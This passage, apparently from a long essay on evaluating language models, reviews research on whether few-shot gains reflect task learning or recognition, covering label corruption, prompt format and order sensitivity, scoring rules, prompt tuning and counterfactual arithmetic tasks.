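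The random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and most models still did clearly better with randomly labeled examples than with none. Raising K above 8 made little difference, whether the labels were right or random.

With only two labels, a random one is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its few-shot gain on multiple choice. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than without examples.

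Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the conditions tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but hardly at all under the channel method. The models evidently used the examples as information about the kind of input text and the possible answers.

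Min and colleagues thought their results suggested that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning strictly means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples. The models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* did not cover tasks where the model writes free text. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) ran a similar test on translation, corrupting one side of the example pairs at a time. Corrupting the source sentences had surprisingly little effect, while corrupting the target sentences could reduce quality drastically. Either change breaks the link between a sentence and its translation, so both should have reduced quality if GPT models had been learning translation from the pairs. The difference makes more sense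 if the examples mainly show what the output should look like.

### Why random labels did not settle the matter

Min and colleagues tested models on established benchmarks with real text and familiar tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Their results show that the models could often do without correct labels, but not that the models were unable to use them. Similarly, someone who speaks French and English could look at ten mismatched sentence pairs, guess that the task is translation and do it well, even if she is also able to learn from matched pairs.

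The average losses were small, but there were exceptions. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that later work had found a substantial loss on classification when the labels were reversed.

Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's predictions, because the model may give the right answer a much lower probability and still rank it first. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen and colleagues (2023) measured probabilities as well as accuracy, and averaged over 100 runs. They found that reversing the labels usually made predictions significantly worse in cases where the model, given the normal labels, had done better than guessing.

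The largest gap in the evidence was for large models. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, and they ran the largest models on only six datasets. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on seven classification tasks, normally with 16 examples per class.

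One experiment reversed the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples would keep its normal accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly would drop from, say, 90% to 10%. The accuracy of small models barely changed. That of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three quarters of the time. Random labels could not have revealed this, because they give the model no consistent rule to follow.

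Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size. Part of this argument is circular, because they counted all versions of GPT-3 as "small", including the one with 175 billion weights, on the grounds that its accuracy fell only to chance when the labels were reversed. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. PaLM is a better comparison because its three versions differ only in size. With every label reversed, accuracy fell as low as 31% in the PaLM models, while versions of PaLM with instruction training never fell below chance. Instruction training had apparently made those models rely more on the usual meanings of the labels, although text-davinci-002, which also had instruction training, still reversed its answers.

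A second experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. This lowered accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better. Instruction training raised the smallest PaLM's average in this experiment by 9.6 points.

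### Recognition and learning measured side by side

Pan and colleagues combined both kinds of manipulation in one experiment, on 16 classification datasets and three families of base models. They compared three conditions:

- Gold: ordinary prompts with correct labels, where the model can use both recognition and learning.
- Random: the same prompts with random labels, where only recognition can help.
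- Abstract: numbers instead of labels, and no wording that identifies the task, so that the model has to learn which number goes with which class.

They found that models tend to use "0" for negative, so even a number can suggest a class. They therefore drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt.

Accuracy in the random condition stayed roughly level as models grew and as the number of examples rose from 8 to 32. The smallest GPT-3 tested, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. In the abstract condition, small models gained little from extra examples, but large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a model from Meta with 66 billion weights did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the proper labels. The largest LLaMA, another Meta model, also improved with more examples but still did worse with arbitrary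 numbers than with the proper labels. The improvement was smaller on tests of whether one sentence follows from another than on tests of sentiment.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues. As they found, correct labels improve accuracy little over random ones when the model is small and the examples are few. The gap widens as the model and the number of examples grow, because accuracy improves with correct labels but not with random ones.

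The largest GPT-3 could use numbers as labels but, in Wei and colleagues' test, could not follow reversed labels. These results are compatible because reversed labels require the model to go against the usual meaning of a word like "positive", while numbers have no such meaning to override.

In large models, however, the random condition may not measure only recognition. A model that can learn from pairs may be misled by random labels, which would lower its score just as its size was improving its recognition. The flat line could result from these two opposite trends.

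It is also unclear how much the models learned in the abstract condition. With two classes, there are only two ways to assign the numbers. A model that already separates good reviews from bad ones, and knows that the labels depend on this distinction, needs only one example to learn which number means which. The other examples help it work out that the labels depend on sentiment, not length or topic, but this is a choice among distinctions it may already know. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that large models can attach new names to a distinction than that they can learn a new distinction.

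Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked recognition and learning during training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did with ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues also combined two small models adaptively, and together these outperformed a model more than twice as large as either. If the two abilities can trade off, a few-shot score might stay steady during training while one ability falls and the other rises.

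### Tasks that leave nothing to recognize

Random labels reduce accuracy much more when the model has no earlier knowledge of the task. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer classified artificial data correctly 78.3% of the time. With shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 49.6%, the same as guessing. When Min and colleagues made almost the same change, accuracy fell by a few points.

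Large language models are harder to test in this way because their training text covers so much. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes one solution, which is to generate the tasks at random. Each task uses a small artificial language defined by a random finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. The model must predict the next symbol. Every language model tested did worse than n-gram models, which count what has tended to follow the last few symbols. No model caught up by writing out its reasoning first. The models may still have learned something from the prompt, but they used the evidence less well than a very simple program. Much stronger models have been released since.

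de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, took on the question on a larger scale. He argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, which asks only that a system reach a low error rate on new cases after seeing examples. How well it learns is then a matter for experiment. According to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the study (2025), de Wynter gave four language models nine tasks based on formal languages and simple programs, with up to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. He also varied how far the test items differed from the examples, and made 5% of the labels wrong to discourage memorization.

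As the number of examples increased, accuracy kept rising, and the choice of model and the style of the prompt mattered less. With enough examples, even prompts whose English instructions had been scrambled into nonsense approached the accuracy of normal ones. The model can hardly have got its information from scrambled instructions, so this is evidence that it was using the examples.

But extra examples helped less when the test items were less like the examples. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning often had the best peak scores, but their scores also fell most when the test items changed in this way. Average accuracy was 94% for finding a pattern in a string but 61% for a task about reversed strings, and accuracy on tasks with similar formal structure differed by as much as 31 points. Older methods such as decision trees sometimes did better on average than the language models.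 De Wynter concluded that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and have a limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks. Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning is more than memorization of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Thousands of examples, and models that do better with none

GPT-3's prompts had room for about a hundred examples at most. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and scores on many tasks rose well beyond their few-shot level. On a sentiment test with swapped labels, the model did badly with few examples, but with enough of them it came close to its accuracy with the normal labels. This suggests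 that some of the failures to override prior knowledge in earlier experiments came from too few examples rather than a fixed limit. Agarwal and colleagues also found that long lists of problems without solutions could improve results on some reasoning tasks. Since those lists contained no answers to learn from, even a gain from hundreds of items may not come from learning a rule.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's scores, and it advised users to describe the problem and the answer format instead.

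R1's scores do not show that it cannot learn from examples. Developers mostly test such models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and a model that can already do these tasks from the instructions alone has little to gain from seeing them solved. The examples may still do harm by suggesting something the tester did not intend, as the single translation pair did with GPT-3. R1's scores show that a model can do very well on benchmarks without any few-shot ability on those tasks, but not how it would do on an unfamiliar task.

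### What each design can separate

Each of these designs rules out only some explanations of a few-shot gain, so strong evidence of task learning would need several of them at once. A tester could draw the rule at random, check that shuffling the answers removes the gain, count the attempts, and measure the score at several values of K.

| Design | What it can tell apart | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
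| Changing K | A gain that comes at once and a gain that builds up | Learning and slow recognition |
| Rewording the request without examples | Skill the model already had and skill that depends on examples | Learning and a request that is still unclear |
| Counting attempts | Doing the task more often and doing it better | The possible causes of doing it better |
| Random labels | The effect of correct pairs and the effect of topic, label set and layout | Being unable to use the pairs and not needing them |
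| Reversed labels | Following the examples and following the labels' usual meaning | Learning a new rule and inverting an old one |
| Meaningless labels | Learning which label goes with which class and relying on the labels' meaning | A new distinction and a new name for a known one |
| Randomly drawn rules | Learning a rule and recalling that same rule from training | Failing to find the rule and failing to carry it out |

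## Experiments that change the prompt's format and the scoring

The experiments described so far mostly changed the examples and kept the rest of the test the same. Others have kept the task and changed only the layout of the prompt, the order of the examples, or how the model's output is scored. These changes can move a score by more than adding examples does, though they should have little effect on a model that has learned the task.

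### From a question to a score

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed a standard way to test base models, and described the choices behind a multiple-choice score. One of their examples is a school science question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Task coercion for such a question takes up to five steps:

1. The tester writes a template, the fixed text around each question. It might put "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, or "Q:" and "A:", with or without an instruction at the top. Any solved examples go above the question in the same layout.
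2. The tester decides how the options appear. In the full-text version, which researchers call cloze, the model never sees a list, and the tester tries each option in turn after "Answer:". In the lettered version, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the answer is a letter.
3. The tester either compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, or lets the model write an answer.
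4. With full-text options, comparing probabilities also requires a rule for handling options of different lengths.
5. If the model writes its answer, the tester needs a rule for extracting it, such as reading the first letter or searching for "the answer is".

Even a space in the prompt can matter, because for most language models a "B" at the start of a line and a "B" after a space are different tokens. The OLMES template therefore puts a space before each letter in the list of answer choices, so that it is the same token as the letter after "Answer:".

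The tester can't always choose freely at the third step, because many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, compares probabilities for open models but uses written answers for closed ones. Part of a gap between an open and a closed model could therefore come from the scoring method.

The fourth step can change the answer without any change in the model. Suppose option A has 2 tokens and a total log-probability of −4, while option B has 6 tokens and a total of −6. (These are natural logarithms, so the model gives A a probability of 1.8% and B 0.25%.) Suppose also that A has 20 characters and B has 24, and that after the bare cue "Answer:", without the question, their log-probabilities are −9 and −8. Gu and colleagues compared four rules, which give these results:

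| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −4 | −6 | A |
| Total divided by number of tokens | −2 | −1 | B |
| Total divided by number of characters | −0.20 | −0.25 | A |
| Total minus the log-probability without the question | 5 | 2 | A |

Scoring options by their total log-probability favors short ones. The average per token favors long stock phrases, because once a model has started one, the remaining tokens are almost certain. Dividing by the number of characters also affects yes-or-no questions, since "yes" is one letter longer than "no", and this slightly raised some models' scores on one benchmark. Pointwise mutual information, which Brown and colleagues used on three datasets, helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase.

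Gu and colleagues tested the scoring rules with 15 base models on ten benchmarks. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 models on one benchmark, and pointwise mutual information was best for all 15 on another. Using one fixed rule per benchmark gave scores that were on average within about a point of those from each model's best rule. The choice between scoring the full text of each answer and scoring its letter had much larger effects.

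### One benchmark, several scores

ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles despite its name. Gu and colleagues collected the scores that different sources had published for the same models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, used full-text options, and Meta used lettered ones for its own models, both with 25 examples. OLMES uses five examples, tests both versions and keeps the higher score. The scores are in per cent:

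| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard | Meta | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

On the leaderboard, Llama3-8B was less than a point ahead of Llama2-13B, but in Meta's results it was 11 points ahead. A paper could report scores from either source as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

The gap was larger still for Llama3-70B, which scored 69.0% with full-text options and 93.7% with letters. A strong model benefits from seeing the options side by side in the lettered version. The eight weakest of the 15 models knew some of the science but couldn't use the letters, since they scored better than chance on the full-text version and close to chance on the lettered one.

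Gu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through training. On a broad test of academic knowledge, its lettered score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens and then rose past its full-text score. The model had mostly learned to answer in letters, a skill developers can also train directly, but a chart of the lettered scores alone would suggest that it had suddenly acquired the knowledge. Some of the jumps dxu listed in the argument over GPT-3 could have a similar cause.

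OLMES fixes these choices for ten benchmarks. It specifies the template, the length rule and five examples, which Gu and colleagues picked by hand so that the correct answers cover the labels evenly. It scores each model on two versions of the questions and keeps the higher score. This compromise lets testers compare weak and strong models, but it also gives every model two chances to score well. If a model did equally well on both versions and its errors on them were independent, luck alone would raise its score on 1,000 questions by up to about one percentage point on average.

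### The order of the examples

The OLMES examples have balanced answers because of problems researchers found in 2021. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify another. They tried ten sets of examples in every possible order. With the 2.7-billion-weight version, reordering the same examples could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

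They traced most of this to three habits:

- GPT-3 favored labels that were common in the prompt.
- It favored labels near the end of the prompt. When three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- It favored words that were common in its training text. In a test of sorting articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

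On the same topic test, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because GPT-3 often repeated the example's label. Such a drop can therefore come from repetition, as well as from an odd prompt layout or a wrong guess about the task.

To correct for these habits, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". A neutral input should get 50% for each label, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided the probability of each label by its probability for the neutral input:

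corrected score of a label = p(label | examples, review) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

If the model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive and 40% of being negative, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the prediction changes to negative. This method, called contextual calibration, raised average accuracy by up to 30 points without additional labeled examples.

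With one of the prompts, GPT-3 would have reached 94% accuracy if the tester had required a probability of 68% instead of 50% to count a review as positive. The model was already separating positive reviews from negative ones, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. An extra example that happened to offset the bias could therefore raise the few-shot score considerably without teaching the model anything about film reviews.

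Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Bad orders usually made a model predict one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues had found. Calibration raised accuracy, but the differences between orders remained large. No order worked well across models. One that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down, and the ranking of orders for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the ranking for the largest GPT-3.

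Larger models varied less across prompts on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on judging whether a sentence was subjective. Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order of examples without more labeled data. They had the model write its own test items, then chose orders for which its predictions covered the labels evenly. This raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms, although the method presumably works best when the real classes are about equally common.

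### Order and examples in newer models

The effect of order is now usually much smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They used ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, and 500 test questions per benchmark. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points (2.3 for GPT-5 Nano), and changing the examples gave 2.3. Lu and colleagues had reported 10.7 points for order with the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 on film reviews. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two testers who each chose an order at random would get scores about 2 points apart on average. That difference is tolerable for many purposes but larger than some of the gaps between models on leaderboards.

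However, averages can hide severe failures. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that comes with standard prompts of five or six solved examples. One task is to decide whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% on 154 clauses and answered "yes" to 98.7% of them. Without the examples, it scored 92.9% on the same clauses and answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the true share of about half.

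The version without examples ended with an explicit request to answer yes or no, so the prompts may have differed in more than the examples. Simpson and colleagues also work for a company that sells a rival system, though this result makes GPT-5.4 look better than their main comparison does. Two Claude models scored above 96% with the standard prompt, so the examples were not misleading in themselves. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.4 had much the same problem as GPT-3 in 2021, giving one answer at the expense of the other. A tester who used only the standard prompt would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 could hardly do the task, when it could do it very well.

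### Changes that keep the meaning

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the formatting. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by varying capitalization, spacing, punctuation and numbering style. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:", or a line break might replace a pair of vertical bars.

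They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst format. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not eliminate this sensitivity to format. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Two randomly chosen formats would usually differ by less, since the spread compares the extremes. But ten formats are unlikely to include the best and worst possible ones.

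Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Using the same format for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores over several formats.

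More recent measurements of the effect of prompt format vary a lot. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports small models' scores on a programming benchmark with two ways of marking where the code begins and ends. Switching markers usually changed scores by a few points, and by 6.2 points in one case, with larger effects on smaller models. *AlienBench* (2026) covers some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model has to imagine a creature from another planet, and the score measures how far the result departs from familiar life. With the original wording, Claude Opus 5.5 led four models, scoring 4.26 against 3.07 for GPT-6 Astra. When the prompt mentioned that the creature had "evolved", GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude, 5.07 against 4.50.

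These ratings are not accuracy scores, and with only ten responses per wording, some of the change is probably due to chance. The word "evolved" also adds something to the request. But even the newest models evidently respond to differences in wording that a tester might think unimportant.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

A model can also give the right answer in a form that the tester's software does not recognize. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, showed this with five small open models on ARC-Challenge. Their software read the first character of each response as the answer, so a response that began with "Let" counted as wrong whatever it concluded. With four ordinary prompts, the models averaged 79.6%. With a fifth prompt that asked them to reason before answering, they averaged 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

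Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same responses. The average rose to 75.5% when they searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and to 80.8% when they added "Final answer:" to the end of each response and made the model choose a letter. The scoring method alone changed the result by more than 60 points. GPT-3's zero on WiC, the word-meaning test, may have had a similar cause.

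*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring of this kind. The researchers tested seven instruction-trained models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They first scored the answers with conventional methods, which for multiple choice meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They then let the models write their answers and had another language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

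With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, as the average correlation between the rankings under two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional software could already recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were stable with both methods.

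On the multiple-choice tests, the models wrote answers for the judge but only assigned probabilities under the other method, so the improvement may come as much from letting them write as from the judge. Results were also weaker on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation for the open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions and found that it was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of them. Its answers to the rest changed between right and wrong at least once, though Hua and colleagues presented the result as evidence of stability. A small model probably guesses at many questions this hard, and its guesses could change with the template while its total score stayed much the same.

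Rigid scoring explains some of the other findings less well. When GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to nearly every contract clause, its answers were readable, but most of its answers on clauses without the promise were wrong. The 2021 studies also tested base models, which have not learned to handle different phrasings of a request. The safest conclusion is that instruction-trained models are usually less sensitive to templates than older scores suggest, with exceptions that testers can't predict.

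### Choosing prompts with hidden examples

When prompts differ so much, testers usually try several on labeled development questions and keep the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that a result obtained this way is not few-shot. If a prompt contains five examples but the tester used a thousand labeled questions to choose it, the whole procedure used 1,005 labeled examples. They called this tuned few-shot learning, and kept the name true few-shot learning for cases where the tester has only the handful of examples.

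Perez and colleagues measured how much tuning helped on a test of factual recall, with questions such as where Dante was born. Nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, each received five examples, and each type of fact had about 12 candidate prompts. To choose a prompt without more labeled examples, they used cross-validation. They hid one of the five examples, measured how well the model predicted it from the other four, repeated this for each example, and picked the prompt that gave the best predictions.

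Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, closing only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice, and it sometimes picked one far worse than average. In tests on smaller models, using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

Some of the 5 to 7 points may be due to luck. Perez and colleagues appear to have selected the best prompt by its accuracy on the same test questions they used to score it, about 120 for each type of fact, and chance tends to inflate the highest of a dozen scores. The direction of the result is still plausible, and tuning can affect comparisons between methods. When they removed the extra labeled examples from a leading few-shot method that adjusts a model's weights, its average score on SuperGLUE fell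 below those of two earlier methods.

Li and colleagues showed that the order of a prompt's examples is easy to tune. They tried up to 128 orders on 1,000 labeled development questions and kept the best. On classification tasks, this order was about 99% as accurate on the test questions as the best order for those questions. About 250 development questions would have been enough, but that is still many times the number of examples in the prompt. The best order for one mathematics benchmark was no better than average on another, so a tester would have to repeat the search for each new task.

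Even a zero-shot score can depend on labeled data. According to Perez and colleagues, OpenAI tuned the prompts and label names for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a training set of 1.28 million labeled images. The prompts alone added about 5% to its "zero-shot" accuracy.

How serious a problem prompt tuning is depends on what the score is supposed to show. Choosing one of 12 prompts conveys at most 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) of information about a task, far too little to teach a model geography, so tuning is a reasonable way to find out what a model already knows. But the tuned score is misleading as evidence that someone with only five labeled examples could get the same result, or that the model worked out the task from five examples alone.

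### Two biases in opposite directions

A few-shot score depends on both guessing the task and doing it, nostalgebraist argued, so it understates the ability of a model that misunderstands the prompt. It also leads people to overestimate how much skill grows with model size, because they tend to credit a larger model's whole improvement to skill.

Benchmark scores can understate the skill of two models and still overstate the difference in skill between them. Suppose a small model identifies the task 40% of the time and, when it does, answers 80% of questions correctly, while a large model identifies it 90% of the time and then answers 85% correctly. If neither gets anything right when it misunderstands the task, they score 32% and 76.5%. Each score is lower than the model's skill, but the scores differ by 44.5 points, while skill differs by only 5.

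Rewriting the prompt until the model understands it would reduce the first problem, but the result would then also depend on the tester's skill. nostalgebraist wrote that such a test measures a combination of human and machine. This approach may also be unfair to small models, since few testers would spend as long finding good prompts for an old model as for a new one.

He proposed an alternative he called ecological evaluation, modeled on how researchers test a mouse by putting food at the end of a maze. The tester trains the model on labeled examples of the task, or trains another program that uses the model, so that misunderstanding is no longer an obstacle. Tested this way, BERT-Large did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did with prompts, although GPT-3 was about 500 times larger. He concluded that either GPT-3 was much more capable than its few-shot scores suggested or the extra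 size had achieved little, and that no one knew which. He later withdrew the claim that no one knew, after reading a paper in which trained prompts made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He also no longer endorsed everything in the essay.

One objection to this method is that training might create the skill it is supposed to reveal. nostalgebraist doubted this, because adjusting only a small set of weights, which mostly strengthens or weakens patterns the model already has, works nearly as well as adjusting all of them. But ecological evaluation can't replace few-shot tests for every purpose, because it measures how well a model can do a task after training, not how much it can learn from a few examples in a prompt.

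### Trained people and unprompted models

Misunderstood tasks can also distort comparisons with people. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) reexamined earlier research that had found language models worse than people at sentences with one clause inside another. For example, a model given "The keys that the man near the cabinets" has to choose between "hold" and "holds". The correct verb is "holds", because its subject is "man", but the other two nouns are plural. The models did worst on sentences with this combination of singular and plural nouns.

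The people in the earlier research did 40 practice trials that included every type of sentence, and they got feedback on their answers throughout the experiment. The models received only the start of each sentence, with no instructions or examples. Their training also encouraged correct answers less than the people's feedback did, since internet text contains plenty of bad grammar.

Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Without a prompt, it did worse than chance on two of the difficult sentence types. He then put two correct sentences in front of each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy," with a simpler structure and different words from the test sentences. With this prompt, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every sentence type. With eight sentences, its error rate was below 10% on every type, and a model a tenth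 of its size also did better than people. When Lampinen added another level of nesting to the test sentences, Chinchilla made many more errors, but still fewer than people had made on the hardest of the original sentences.

He also reanalyzed the data from the human participants. They seem to have performed close to chance when they first saw the most difficult sentences, even after training, so they too may have needed practice with the task to show what they could do.

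The two tests still differ, since the people looked for grammatical errors in Italian while the models completed English sentences. The results also do not show that Chinchilla learned grammar from its prompt. Two short sentences can hardly teach a model how English verbs agree with their subjects, and Lampinen suggested that they lead it to expect correct grammar in the text that follows. If so, the prompt helped Chinchilla recognize the task, and in the original comparison a failure to recognize the task was mistaken for a lack of grammatical ability.

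### What a report has to state

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends that studies publish at least the exact template, the settings for generating text, the order of items, the number of prompts tried and the method of combining their scores. The evidence above suggests a somewhat longer list for a few-shot score:

- The full prompt, including every example and how the answer options appear.
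- The scoring method, with its length rule or extraction rule, and preferably the model's complete responses, so that others can rescore them as Karmakar and Chatterjee did.
- Every prompt the tester considered, and the number of labeled examples used to choose among them, which Perez and colleagues would count as part of K.
- The range of scores over several reasonable prompts.
- The exact version of the model and the date of the test, together with the harness if the model acts in an environment, as in ARC-AGI-3.

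The date of a test matters because companies can change a model without changing its name. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 seven questions about invented spacecraft regulations, ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong. By April, the model of the same name answered most of them correctly.

By these standards, "Llama3-8B scored 79.3% on ARC-Challenge" gives little information. A fuller statement would be that the base model, after five fixed examples in the OLMES template, gave the highest probability to the correct letter on 79.3% of 1,172 test questions, and that this was higher than its score with full-text options. Establishing few-shot ability also requires a score from a zero-shot prompt that the tester has worked on just as carefully.

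## Experiments that change the rules of a familiar task

A randomly drawn task leaves a model little to recognize, but it can be so strange that a failure is hard to interpret. Some researchers have instead used counterfactual tasks, in which they change one rule of a task that models do well so that remembered answers are wrong. An early proposal for such a test came out of the argument over GPT-3's arithmetic.

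### GPT-3's synthetic tasks

For GPT-3's synthetic tasks, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 10,000 items for each word puzzle, and collected 374 analogy questions of a kind once used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Task | K in the few-shot condition | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
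| Two-digit addition | 50 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 50 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 50 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 50 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Letter cycling | 100 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagrams with the first two and last two letters in place | 100 | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagrams with only the first and last letters in place | 100 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
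| SAT analogies | 20 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers to three-digit addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the 2,000 problems in their test and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a calculation error rather than a memory error.

The word puzzles are less artificial than they look. The answers came from the 10,000 most frequent English words of suitable length, so familiarity with English helps a model turn "criroptuon" into "corruption". Anagrams are also a common pastime, so the task may not have been new to GPT-3.

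With one example, GPT-3 scored above the college applicants' average of 57% on the analogies. It answered 43 more questions correctly with twenty examples than with none. The first example accounted for 20 of those and the other nineteen for 23. The test has so few questions that chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so this split is approximate.

The invented-word experiment that impressed nostalgebraist was smaller still. He counted six successes, but Brown and colleagues had written the first sentence as an example, so GPT-3 produced only five. A model that succeeds just 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in twenty. The five sentences are still evidence that GPT-3 used the definitions it was given, because it can't have known from training that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument. But it already knew about musical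 instruments, so it had to attach a new name to a familiar idea, much as large models later did with "foo" and "bar".

### Two explanations of the arithmetic

nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 was calculating and not looking answers up, and saw two ways it could be doing so. It might have built a working model of real arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. Or it might have a general skill at picking up formal systems, with ordinary addition as one case among many. He thought both could be true to some degree.

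The solved examples would matter much only if GPT-3 had the general skill. One commenter, dmtea, was sure that it did and that it had worked out what addition was from its 50 examples. GPT-3's zero-shot score on two-digit sums counts against this. Another commenter made the better argument that one general skill would explain the results on arithmetic, analogies and invented words together. nostalgebraist replied that analogies and invented words depend on knowing English, and that his question was about systems with no relation to English.

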